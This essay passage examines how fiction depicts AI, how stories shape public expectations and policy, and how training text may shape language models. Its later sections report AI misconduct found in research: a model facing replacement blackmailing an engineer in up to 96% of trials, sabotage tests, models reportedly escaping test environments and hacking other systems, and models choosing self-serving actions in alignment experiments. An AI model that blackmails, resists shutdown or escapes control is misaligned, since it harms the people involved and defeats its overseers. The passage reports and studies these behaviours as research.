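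Reviews probably didn't determine how much fiction changed. When Noessel averaged critics' ratings from Rotten Tomatoes, stories in which AI evolves quickly scored 62%, and stories in which AIs are just citizens scored 65%.

### New robots at about our level

Some of the most admired machine characters of the past decade would not have surprised a reader in 1960. Martha Wells's novella *All Systems Red* (2017), which won the Hugo and Nebula awards, introduced Murderbot, a security robot made partly of cloned human tissue. Murderbot has disabled the device that forced it to obey orders and could now kill freely, but it prefers to watch television serials and avoid talking to the humans it guards.

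Murderbot thinks faster than a person and can watch many cameras at once, but its judgement, fears and sense of humour are on a human scale. In the second novella, *Artificial Condition* (2018), it meets the mind of a research ship, which it calls ART. ART is powerful enough to crush Murderbot's mind at once, but Wells makes it depend on this human-level mind for company and for help understanding stories. ART asks to watch television with Murderbot because it follows the plots better through Murderbot's reactions.

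Ian McEwan set *Machines Like Me* (2019) in an alternative 1982 in which Alan Turing is still alive. Charlie spends an inheritance on Adam, one of the first 25 convincing artificial humans. Adam falls in love with Charlie's girlfriend, makes money on the markets faster than Charlie ever could, and can disable his own off switch. But the crisis comes from his strict honesty, which leads him to report a lie the girlfriend told in court, and not from any growth in his intelligence. As he is dying, he recites a poem about how machines like him will one day surpass and outlast people, so McEwan clearly knew the argument for an intelligence explosion, but none happens in the novel.

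Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021) is narrated by Klara, an Artificial Friend, a solar-powered robot that a mother buys for her sick daughter, Josie. Klara is, if anything, more innocent than the people around her. She notices tiny changes in their moods but believes that the Sun can be persuaded to cure Josie. Machines have taken many skilled people's jobs, and newer models of Artificial Friend are already in the shops. Parents pay to have their children's genes edited so that they will do better at school, which is how Josie became ill. Technology advances quickly around Klara, but she stays much the same and ends up in a scrapyard.

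The absence of an intelligence explosion is easy to explain in McEwan's and Ishiguro's novels, because both take place when human-level machines are new and nothing in them requires machines to stay at that level. It is harder to explain in Wells's work, where the characters live in an age of interstellar travel, but at least one machine there, ART, is more intelligent than humans.

Noessel may have been too quick to dismiss characters like these. In Sci-fi interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018), he listed stories in which AIs are regular citizens among the ideas that concern screenwriters but not researchers, because he thought general AI was a long way off. He also wrote that wanting to become human makes little sense for a machine, although it can be a good way to explore what being human means. Klara and Murderbot are still human-level robots, but unlike Data, Klara doesn't want to become human,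 and Murderbot is appalled by the idea.

### Films and series of 2025 and 2026

Recent films show the same mixture. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), an AI called the Entity takes over one country's nuclear weapons after another. Readers of *Colossus* in 1966 would have recognized the plot, except for the ending, in which the hero wins by trapping the machine on a handheld storage device. In *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (2026), a man from the future arrives at a Los Angeles diner and recruits the customers to stop a dangerous AI.

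Others still have machines that an actor can play. Apple turned *All Systems Red* into a television series, *Murderbot* (2025), with Alexander Skarsgård in the title role. In *Tron: Ares* (2025), a military program gets a human body that lasts only 29 minutes, and he looks for the code that will let him keep it. In *Mercy* (2026), an AI judge played by Rebecca Ferguson gives a detective 90 minutes to prove that he didn't kill his wife.

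*Companion* (2025) comes closest to making the human-level ceiling part of the plot. Iris is a robot but doesn't know it. Her boyfriend controls her intelligence with a slider on his phone and keeps it at 40%. When she gets hold of the phone, she moves the slider to 100%. She becomes much cleverer than he is, but she remains a frightened young woman trying to get out of a house in the woods. Even the slider's maximum seems to be a level of intelligence that the audience can understand.

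These titles are a selection of well-known ones, so they can't be used to estimate the share of either kind. They show that studios were still paying for both kinds while real AI systems were improving faster than ever.

### An addition more than a replacement

Human-level robots are still common in new stories, and only some of those stories explain them, so the intelligence explosion has not replaced the older tradition. *Star Trek* is one series that has added an explanation where its older stories had none. *Star Trek: Picard* (2020) is set in 2399, about thirty years after Data's adventures on the *Enterprise*. The Federation has banned artificial people because a group of them destroyed its shipyards on Mars. A secret society of Romulans supports the ban for a reason closer to Good's. They believe that artificial minds will keep evolving until something far greater arrives and destroys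 all other life.

*Picard* gave a reason for the lack of superhuman machines, as Vinge expected. But its writers did this to give the plot a conspiracy, and they still cast Brent Spiner as Data. Most stories about humanlike robots give no reason at all. For example, viewers of *Star Wars* have apparently never needed an explanation for why R2-D2 doesn't design a better version of itself.

The change seems to have been largest in far-future novels whose readers expect plausible science. It was smaller in film and television, where superhuman computers had been villains since the 1960s and the main novelty was a machine that becomes more intelligent than people during the story. Literary novels seem to have changed least, perhaps because a robot who is almost a person suits their usual subjects of love, class and loneliness.

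The most widely discussed story of an intelligence explosion in 2025 was *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, none of them a professional novelist or screenwriter. It describes month by month how a fictional company uses each AI system to help build the next. It has two endings, and in one of them the machines kill nearly everybody. Kokotajlo and his colleagues presented it as a serious forecast. They could describe the design work that film-makers leave out partly because they did without almost everything else that a novel or film needs. The story has hardly any individual characters and no romance between humans and robots.

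## How does fiction shape public expectations of advanced AI?

Kokotajlo and his colleagues wanted readers to treat *AI 2027* as a forecast. Nobody asks that of *Star Wars*, but critics often assume that people expect real machines to be like the ones they have seen on screen. This assumption combines three claims:

- People know about AI through stories.
- Stories make people more afraid of AI, or more hopeful about it.
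- Stories determine how capable people expect machines to become.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. Someone may think of the Terminator whenever AI comes up and still use a chatbot happily. Someone else may have learned from films to fear AI without wondering whether machines will stop at human level. Only the claim about capability directly concerns the human-level ceiling, and researchers have studied it least.

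### Do people know AI through stories?

In 2017 and 2018, the Royal Society (Britain's national academy of sciences) and a Cambridge research centre held four workshops on stories about AI, attended by more than 150 scientists, scholars, journalists, policymakers and others. According to the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), popular portrayals in the English-speaking West usually give AI a humanlike body and tend to show it either solving humanity's problems or enslaving us. Most people know little about the technology, so they base their expectations on products they have used and stories they have come across.

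According to the report, the stories are also alike because studios prefer to fund films that resemble earlier successes. The *Terminator* series, for example, began in 1984 and was about to reach its sixth film. The report summarizes expert discussion, so it is better evidence of what specialists believed than of what the public had learned from films.

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal analysed an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population, of whom 85% had heard of AI. 622 people answered a question about how they would describe AI to a friend. About 42% of them described computers doing something like thinking or learning, and 25% mentioned robots. Only 14 people, or about 2%, mentioned fiction. Every work they named was a film or television series, and Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* came up more often than *The Terminator*.

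Films may have influenced the answers about robots, but people also see robots in factories and robot vacuums at home. The survey can't show where the idea came from.

Fiction came up far more often in *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), for which Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. None studied science or engineering. Fifty brought up science fiction unprompted, though only 15 said they liked it. Some knew the plots only from jokes and other people's remarks. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

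The difference between 2% and 83% probably comes mostly from the questions. The British respondents wrote a short description of AI, whereas the Hungarian students talked for at least half an hour and had to imagine very good and very bad futures. People seem to draw on films much more when they imagine a future, especially a bad one, than when they explain the technology. The students found few stories to help them imagine good futures, and most of their ideas for these were vague or close to the present, such as robots that wash the dishes.

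### Do stories change attitudes?

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, combined focus groups with an online survey that received 1,222 responses from Americans. They found that people's beliefs about AI in entertainment were correlated with their beliefs about AI in reality, but the correlation doesn't establish the cause. Films may have taught people that AI is dangerous, or people who already thought so may notice and remember the dangerous machines.

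The direction of the correlation also depends on the technology. In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, those who watched more science fiction were more in favour of developing mind uploading, but they were not significantly more likely to think that anyone would succeed. Science fiction fans have been less supportive of armed robots.

The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young used a survey experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to test whether science fiction affects views on autonomous weapons. As they explain on the politics site Good Authority, they asked people which of a series of popular science fiction films and television programmes they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that they had the films in mind, and the other half answered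 them afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" increased opposition to them.

Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, even more so if they answered the film questions first. Carpenter and Young called the effect among fans strong but gave no figure in their summary. When people explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction.

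The researchers could choose the order of the questions but not how many films people had seen, so the general difference between fans and other people is only a correlation. People who already distrust military technology may enjoy films about it going wrong. The extra opposition among fans who were reminded of the films is better evidence of an effect, but a result that appears in only one subgroup is more likely to be a fluke.

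The experiment found no overall effect, but it could also have missed an influence that films had years earlier. Nearly everyone in both halves of the sample had presumably already picked up the idea of a killer robot by then. If films had already made the whole country more nervous, a reminder might add nothing.

Brewer, Wilson and their colleagues ran a similar experiment in another nationally representative American survey, varying both the text and the pictures people saw. Text presenting AI as social progress produced more support for it than text presenting it as a Pandora's box. Pictures of menacing film AIs made no difference by themselves, but they changed how the text affected people.

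In both experiments, people saw only a question, a label or a picture. Appel, a psychologist, and his colleagues instead showed people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role, while a comparison group watched a different film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea afterwards of what humanoid robots are. This is evidence that a story can change how people think about a machine, but a clearer idea of a machine does not imply fearing it or expecting it to be cleverer.

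Self-reports also suggest an influence. Of the 60 students Vicsek and Pinter interviewed, 52 said that science fiction had affected their thinking. Seven of the eight who denied it still mentioned science fiction during the interview. A few students found the films so negative that they became more positive about AI.

By 2026, people also had more immediate worries about AI. Euronews (2026) reports a British survey, co-authored by Bobby Duffy of King's College London, in which about four in ten people thought that AI had more disadvantages than advantages. Duffy said that the public felt more fear than excitement and was particularly concerned about jobs. Such fears can arise without any influence from fiction, for example when someone's employer stops hiring trainees.

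### Do stories set the level people expect?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Researchers could do so by randomly assigning people to a story about a human-level robot, a story about a superintelligence, or a story without machines. They could then ask people what they expect machines to be able to do in twenty years, and ask again some weeks later to see if any difference between the groups had lasted.

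The British survey asked about two ideas that resemble the two kinds of machine in fiction. One was that AI might become "the perfect friend", which is fairly close to the human-level companion. The other was that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us. The table compares these with the two statements that people knew best.

| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Likely | Unlikely | Concerned | Excited |
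|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 48% | 5% | 13% | 29% |
| Replace the need for humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 35% | 12% | 51% | 8% |
| Make computers more powerful than us | 44% | 30% | 16% | 45% | 7% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 18% | 26% | 30% | 11% |

People rated likelihood and their feelings from 1 to 10. Cave and colleagues counted only scores of 1 to 3 and 8 to 10, so the remaining respondents gave a score of 4 to 7 or no rating. Between 20% and 23% of each age group expected more powerful computers to affect them in their lifetime.

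The friend scored lower than the powerful computer on both familiarity and likelihood, even though Noessel found that human-level characters greatly outnumber superintelligences on screen. This is weak evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people expect the kind of machine they see most often in fiction. "More powerful" could mean in charge of us rather than cleverer than us, and a friend "ready to meet our every desire" is hard to believe in. The survey also asked whether people had heard these ideas in the media or in conversation, so some of their familiarity may have come from the news rather than fiction.

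Vicsek and Pinter came closest to asking what level of ability people expect from machines, and when. The students they interviewed mostly thought that machine uprisings and dictatorships could happen only in part, and typically not for 100 to 200 years. They considered helpful household machines much more achievable. So they expected modest machines soon and overwhelming ones a century or two later, with no sign of the rapid transition Good expected. Someone who had learned from films that machines stop at about human level might picture the future in much the same way. But the interviewers had asked about the next 50 to 100 years, which may have encouraged distant dates, and the students could simply have been cautious.

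The students Vicsek and Pinter studied in 2021–22 often assumed that machines would not match human creativity in the foreseeable future. By 2024–25, after ChatGPT had appeared, that assumption had largely gone. Each period involved different students, so the study could not show whether any individual had changed their mind. Still, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had not changed, which suggests that using a capable machine raises expectations more than watching one in a film.

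A study of social robots, based on 13 interviews and an online survey of 433 people, found that experience of robots in the media was associated with high expectations of their skills. The survey can't establish which came first, and people with high expectations of a household robot may still expect it to be much less capable than a person.

Other evidence is expert opinion. Slocombe argued in *What science fiction tells us about our trouble with AI* that popular culture assumes AI always means a machine with the general abilities of a human. Beth Singler, who studies the religious and social side of AI, suggested in TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us "good" AI* that stories reinforce our habit of treating fluent communication as a sign of intelligence, because an AI in a story has to be able to talk to the other characters. If she is right, stories would lead people to overrate a chatbot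 that talks well and underrate a system that designs proteins but doesn't talk. She does not blame science fiction for the habit, since it is older than the genre.

Pollsters now ask about advanced AI more often, but the results don't establish how fiction shapes people's expectations. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a poll of 2,000 American adults in which 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. This measures what people want, and they can want to forbid something without expecting it to happen. Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* reports on what appears to be the King's College survey. Nearly six in ten people agreed that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Machines able to do that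 would be close to human level in much office work. The question repeated a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, so the result shows at most that people find him believable, and is little evidence of the influence of films.

### The Terminator in the news

Campaigners who worry about superintelligence also criticize how fiction portrays AI. Emilia Javorsky, a director at the Future of Life Institute, recalled in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that a Terminator used to appear in every article about the group's early work on superintelligence. She objected that the image suggests a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", whereas real AI systems are not malevolent.

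Nobody seems to have counted the articles, and "every" is probably an exaggeration, but others noticed the same habit. The Royal Society called the Terminator "the image of choice" for many British newspapers and news sites in discussions of AI safety. It blamed editors' need for advertising income and the pressure to find a striking picture quickly. IBTimes UK's *Rise of the Terminator?* used the film to introduce an opinion poll that also covered driverless cars and robots for the home.

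The picture also misrepresents the campaigners' argument by showing one of Skynet's man-shaped soldiers instead of Skynet itself, the mind that threatens humanity in the films. When this soldier appears beside an article on superintelligence, a mind that nobody could outthink, readers picture something a person might outrun or shoot.

It is less clear whether any of this changed what readers believed. Carpenter concluded that the term "killer robots" seemed to affect how the media covered the campaign against autonomous weapons, but did not frighten the public. The pictures in Brewer and Wilson's experiment also had no effect by themselves. The campaigners may therefore be right about how newspapers cover the subject but wrong about the damage this coverage does.

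Vicsek and Pinter suggest that fiction may do harm by leading people to dismiss a real concern because it sounds like the plot of a film. They did not measure this effect, and surveys of fear would miss it, but it would explain why people who consider the danger serious dislike the most frightening depiction of it. Frightening stories may also do some good. Some participants in the Royal Society's workshops thought that fear of nuclear power had partly helped, because it pushed the industry to take safety seriously.

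### Two warnings about reasoning from stories

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom gave one reason to distrust our sense of what is plausible. Much of what people hear about the future comes from novels, films and television, whose writers choose entertaining events. Those events become familiar, which makes them seem more likely than they are. Bostrom called this good-story bias. He pointed out that hardly any films show humanity suddenly going extinct, without warning and with nothing to replace it. That would be dull to watch, but it may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots.

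Yudkowsky described a related mistake in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. People who bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* in an argument about AI know the events never happened, yet they reason as if the film were a case from history. The film can't serve as evidence the way a historical case can, because an author chose its events to suit the story.

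Fiction writers also have to choose a single course of events, whereas an honest forecaster assigns probabilities to several. Yudkowsky made fun of this difference by imagining an adventure story whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. Choosing a single course makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true. If a story about the future depends on ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 11%.

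Knowing that a story is exaggerated doesn't stop it from shaping expectations. Yudkowsky worried that people start from the film and then adjust, and psychologists have found that people usually adjust too little from their starting point. Vicsek and Pinter's students reasoned in a very similar way, typically holding that science fiction contains some truth but greatly exaggerates it. A student who reasons this way may still expect a robot uprising, only smaller and later, when it would be better to ask what she would expect if she had never heard of one.

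Both warnings are reasons to doubt the human-level companion as a forecast. A robot like Data appeals to an audience because he can make friends, suffer an injustice and misunderstand a joke. A system that could prove new theorems but forgot its friends every evening would be hard to write into a weekly series. If viewers come to expect that machines will naturally settle at Data's mixture of abilities, they are basing a belief about engineering on a choice made for dramatic reasons.

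A machine that instantly becomes a god also makes a good story. In Fredric Brown's "Answer", this happens when a single machine is switched on, to its builders' horror. People who picture a single awakening are borrowing from fiction as much as those who picture a robot butler. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not require a sudden awakening, and a real transition might involve several companies, years of partial success, and arguments over whether anything important had happened yet.

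These warnings are reasons not to treat fiction as evidence, but they are not themselves evidence about the future. A film's depiction of a future is no reason to believe or disbelieve that it will happen, so "that's just science fiction" is a poor reply to an argument. The same applies to *AI 2027*. Its month-by-month detail makes the events feel more likely than they are, so readers have to judge the forecast by the reasoning that Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave for it.

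### Both pictures beside the machines of 2026

Real systems have so far resembled neither picture. Stone (2025) interviewed Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, at the end of 2025 for *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*. The best models could already outperform people on some tests of mathematics and coding, but Bengio put their planning at "the level of a child" and considered their spatial reasoning poor. He expected progress to stay uneven, so there might never be a moment when machines reach the human level.

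Three results from 2026 show how uneven the abilities were:

- In June, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had beaten debate champions at persuasion. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.
- In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. The best score had been about 5% in July 2025, on an earlier version of the set.
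- The same month, the ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar game-like puzzles that people can solve completely. Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions. With software features designed by OpenAI to help it manage information, it scored 99.9%.

Current AI systems are much better at mathematics than a human-level companion would be, but they need help with puzzles that a machine god could solve alone. By 2026, machines could also be better than professionals at persuading strangers, which is especially unlike older fiction. For decades, writers portrayed machines such as Asimov's Speedy and *Star Trek*'s Data as brilliant at calculation but clumsy with people.

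However, uneven abilities are not a reason to think that machines will stay near human level, because weaknesses can disappear quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score by any leading model was about half of one per cent, but that weakness disappeared in six months.

In *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, published on his personal website in November, Yu (2026) scored stories on how closely they matched real AI in how people create their machines, what the machines can do, and how people then use them. Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) came first with 65. Its characters spend years teaching digients, digital creatures that a company sells as companions. The company fails, and the owners struggle to pay for moving the digients to newer software. Yu gave the story 8.5 out of 10 for use but only 4.7 for abilities, partly because the digients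 take years to grow up.

Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* came fourth, with the highest score for abilities in the top five. Yu liked that Mike, the novel's computer, has uneven abilities. Mike learns which jokes are funny by having two people rate them. Yu compares this to how AI now learns from human judgements. *Her* tied with another story for the best prediction of an assistant that ordinary people would use.

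The scores are Yu's own judgement, made after he knew how things had turned out. He also chose the stories and the qualities to score. He agrees with the novelist Ursula Le Guin that science fiction is not really meant to predict. His categories favour stories about teaching and selling AI, which may be why a writer who rejects the intelligence explosion scored highest. The five highest-scoring stories all got zero for machines that make discoveries through research. Yu found no story from before 2017 in which widely used chatbots were followed within a few years by programs that discover new mathematics.

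## Have stories influenced those who build and govern AI, and the systems themselves?

When a real machine resembles one in a story, as in Yu's ranking, the writer may have guessed well, or an engineer may have read the story and built the machine. We can't tell which from the resemblance alone. Engineers also mention science fiction for many reasons, and one who names a program after a fictional computer may have designed it the same way anyway. The best evidence of influence is a decision that would have been different without the story.

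### Science fiction in research papers

Some researchers have looked for influence by counting mentions of fictional robots in computing publications. In *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* (2019), Mubin, Wadibhasme and colleagues searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for 18 famous fictional robots and found 121 relevant mentions in 102 publications from 1973 to 2017.

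Most mentions of fictional robots in the papers were neutral or utopian, although newspapers writing about AI safety have tended to refer to the Terminator. Philosophical papers mentioned fictional robots more often than technical ones. This suggests that computer scientists think of these robots more when they reflect on their field than when they design something.

Relevant mentions of any of the 18 robots were also very rare, appearing in only about one publication in 4,800. This figure is based on the almost 490,000 records the library held in January 2018, when Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018) searched part of it for *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*.

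Jordan and colleagues searched 5,812 papers from CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, for the phrase "science fiction" and its variants. They appeared in 83 papers, or 1.4%. In 31 of these, the phrase had nothing to do with the research, as when a film recommendation system listed science fiction among its genres. Only 21 papers named a particular work or author. A 1992 panel discussion whose members included Rucker and Vinge was among the papers that used the phrase most.

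These low counts may understate fiction's influence. The CHI search would miss a paper that discusses *Star Trek* without calling it science fiction, and researchers may leave out an inspiration that reviewers would find frivolous. However, a paper can also mention science fiction without having been influenced by it. *Investigating the Intersection of Science Fiction, Human-Computer Interaction and Computer Science Research* (Jordan, 2018), a dissertation plan, described the evidence linking science fiction to specific projects as typically anecdotal.

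Even a good anecdote about fiction inspiring technology can be misleading. In the film *Minority Report* (2002), a detective sorts through visions of future murders by waving his gloved hands in front of a screen. John Underkoffler, the film's science adviser, had brought the idea for these gesture controls from his own research. Someone who knew only that he demonstrated a working version in 2010 could easily conclude that engineering had copied fiction.

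### What the heads of AI companies say about fiction

Several heads of AI companies have talked about particular stories. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, named two of SpaceX's rocket-landing ships after starships in Banks's Culture novels, but the names don't affect how the ships work. xAI's chatbot, Grok, takes its name from a word Heinlein invented for *Stranger in a Strange Land* (1961). Grok is slightly better evidence of fiction's influence, because xAI said in 2023 that it had modelled the chatbot on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and gave it a joking, rebellious manner to match. If so, fiction affected Grok's tone, though not how well it could reason.

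Near the end of his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei used Banks's novel *The Player of Games* to make a political argument. He pointed out that Gurgeh wins by playing according to the Culture's values, and took this as an illustration of how fairness and cooperation might win in the real world. Yet in the same essay he complained that people who discuss radical futures with AI often sound too much like science fiction. He clearly admires the novel, but he doesn't say it changed anything Anthropic built.

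Sam Altman came closer to following a story. In May 2024, on the day OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation, he posted the word "her". Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced Samantha in the film *Her*, then said that Altman had asked her the previous September to voice the system, and that she had refused. She thought one of the voices OpenAI released sounded very like her own. OpenAI withdrew that voice but said it belonged to another actress, whom the company had cast before approaching Johansson.

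If Altman wanted Johansson because of *Her*, the film influenced whom OpenAI tried to hire. It is much harder to show that OpenAI built a talking assistant because of the film, since engineers had been working on talking machines for decades.

### Presidents at the cinema

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he and Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is an AI called the Entity, at Camp David. Reed said that if Biden had not been worried about AI before, he "saw plenty more to worry about" afterwards.

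Reed was there, so his account is good evidence that the film made an impression, but it does little to show that the film led to the order. The White House had published a blueprint for an AI bill of rights in October 2022, nine months before the film opened. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard what voice cloning could do. The film may have added some urgency to work that was already under way.

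An older case has a clearer chain of events. In June 1983, President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan in *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a few days later whether this could really happen. A week later, the general told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. The inquiry led to a presidential directive on computer security in 1984. The film prompted a question that Reagan might not otherwise have asked. But the directive was about people breaking into computers and didn't address the film's other danger, a machine that fights a war by itself.

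Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, thinks stories have a much broader influence than this. In his column of 23 October, Ed Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, draws on a new book by the historian Jill Lepore to describe a contradiction in how the industry talks. AI's advocates claim that the technology is incredibly dangerous but that they must build it as fast as possible. They also claim that nobody can govern it, so only the industry can regulate itself. He sums up the companies' motives as "The singularity is near, but the IPO is nearer." Finn thinks this way of talking makes the present course of AI seem inevitable when it results from human choices.

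Finn also accuses the companies of misreading their favourite dystopias, and asks how anyone could treat *Her*, let alone *The Terminator*, as something to aim for. His examples are Altman's reference to *Her* and researchers' nervous jokes about creating Skynet, though those jokes could equally mean that the researchers have taken the film as a warning.

Finn's account is a plausible interpretation of how companies talk, but he doesn't identify an official whose decision a story changed. Officials in 2026 also had more direct reasons to act. Finn begins by describing AI models that had escaped from their test environments and hacked into other companies' systems, which would worry a government even if its officials knew no stories about dangerous AI.

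### How a story could affect a language model

Finn also claims that stories about what AI might be shape what it becomes. For language models, this can be literally true. In a stage called pretraining, a developer trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which includes novels, film summaries and arguments about both. The developer then trains the model further to behave as a helpful assistant.

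Anthropic's researchers think that pretraining teaches a model to imitate a huge range of real and fictional characters, and that the assistant is one of them. This theory, which Anthropic calls the *persona selection model*, implies that the assistant might pick up habits from other AI characters. Anthropic says that being an AI carries "concerning baggage", and gives HAL 9000 and the Terminator as examples. In the most famous scenes where engineers are about to switch off an AI, the AI fights back, and a model asked to continue such a scene might write the same thing.

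This is a theory of how fiction could influence AI systems. Testing it requires changing a model's training data and checking whether its behaviour changes.

### Asking a model what HAL should have done

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), a well-known paper on AI and science fiction, tests whether current models would make better decisions than fictional machines do, not whether stories have influenced AI. The researchers asked a language model to list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical choice. For each choice, the model described the situation, what the machine did, and good and bad alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions from 824 works, 95 of them scientific books rather than stories.

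Three human raters then marked each answer to 51 of the questions as desirable or undesirable. These questions came from *R.U.R.*, "Runaround", *2001*, *The Terminator*, the robot film *WALL-E* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The main results cover the 189 answers on which all three raters agreed.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the raters 79.4% of the time, while the fictional machines' own decisions agreed with them only 21.2%. When Sermanet and colleagues gave Gemini Asimov's Three Laws to apply, in their original wording, it scored 91.0%. Its best score with any list of rules was 95.8%, using the Three Laws after a language model had amended them once.

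The researchers also told Gemini to swap its ideas of good and bad. Its score fell to 23.3% without any rules, but was 70.9% with the original Three Laws and 92.3% with 128 rules generated from science fiction and revised ten times. A long, specific list seems to leave a corrupted model less room for interpretation.

The comparison with fictional machines is unfair, because stories need something to go wrong. Gemini also had an easier task than HAL, because it only had to judge options that somebody else had written. A language model wrote the questions from its memory of each work, so some are inaccurate. In one, Skynet launches its missiles to preserve life on Earth, but in the film it attacks because it sees people as a threat to itself.

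Sermanet and colleagues also suggest that their results challenge the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. They argue that a machine clever enough to take over the world would probably understand that its makers didn't want the planet turned into paperclips. But a machine can understand what people want and still do something else. In a test by Anthropic, a model that was about to be replaced wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and then carried it out.

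### More stories about bad machines, or fewer

*SciFi-Benchmark* uses fiction to test models, so it can't show whether fiction changed them. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by comparing four small language models trained on different amounts of text about AI.

One model learned from ordinary web text. The researchers removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile fictional machines such as HAL, from the text for a second model. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus millions of new documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved either badly or well. Language models wrote all the new documents, which included research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film summaries.

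The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them harmful but useful to an AI pursuing its own goals. In one situation, based on *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor must decide whether to make the successor loyal to the developers or to the AI itself. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

| What the model learned from | Situations the new documents covered | Situations they did not cover |
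|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would pick the harmful action half the time. The extra documents about bad AI therefore moved the model from slightly better than chance to roughly chance, but made no difference in situations they didn't cover. The documents about good AI had a far larger effect, which carried over to new situations.

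Further training as an assistant complicated the pattern. The model that had learned about well-behaved AI still chose the harmful action only 9% of the time when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on extra documents about bad AI now did better than the ordinary one too. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. If so, including stories about hostile AI in the training text might even help.

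Teaching with actual stories worked poorly. The researchers rewrote thousands of pieces of old fiction, including *Huckleberry Finn*, to include a happy and steadfast AI companion. They also tried almost 29,000 new stories about an admirable character. Both did much worse than the article-style documents, which closely resembled the test questions. Much of each story was plot and scenery, and the admirable character was often not the main one.

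The experiment's filter removed technical papers about dangerous AI as well as novels, so the results can't show how much each contributed. They are much better evidence that writing about AI in general affects a model than that fiction does. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones and were tested only on choosing between written options. The experiment didn't vary how intelligent the AIs in the text were, so it didn't test whether training on many stories about human-level robots leads a model to treat itself as human-level.

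It is also unclear when in training such text matters most. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the good documents only near the end of pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding reflections on good values from the start worked better than adding them at the end. Those reflections were first-person comments on ordinary documents, not stories about AI, which may explain some of the difference.

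### Anthropic writes better stories

Anthropic had a practical reason to care about this. In an experiment set in a fictional company, its models learned that someone was about to shut them down and was having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail that person in up to 96% of trials.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer technical account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) blame a gap in the model's training. Anthropic had taught Claude to behave well mostly in ordinary chats, not when working alone with software tools. They think that in this unfamiliar setting the model treated its instructions as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. They add that it "most likely" learned from science fiction what to expect of an AI.

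They have some evidence for the first part of this explanation. In a similar test involving sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The part about science fiction is a guess. A press report, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, repeats the guess in its headline, but also quotes the company blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That could include a lot of non-fiction, such as research papers on how AI might go wrong.

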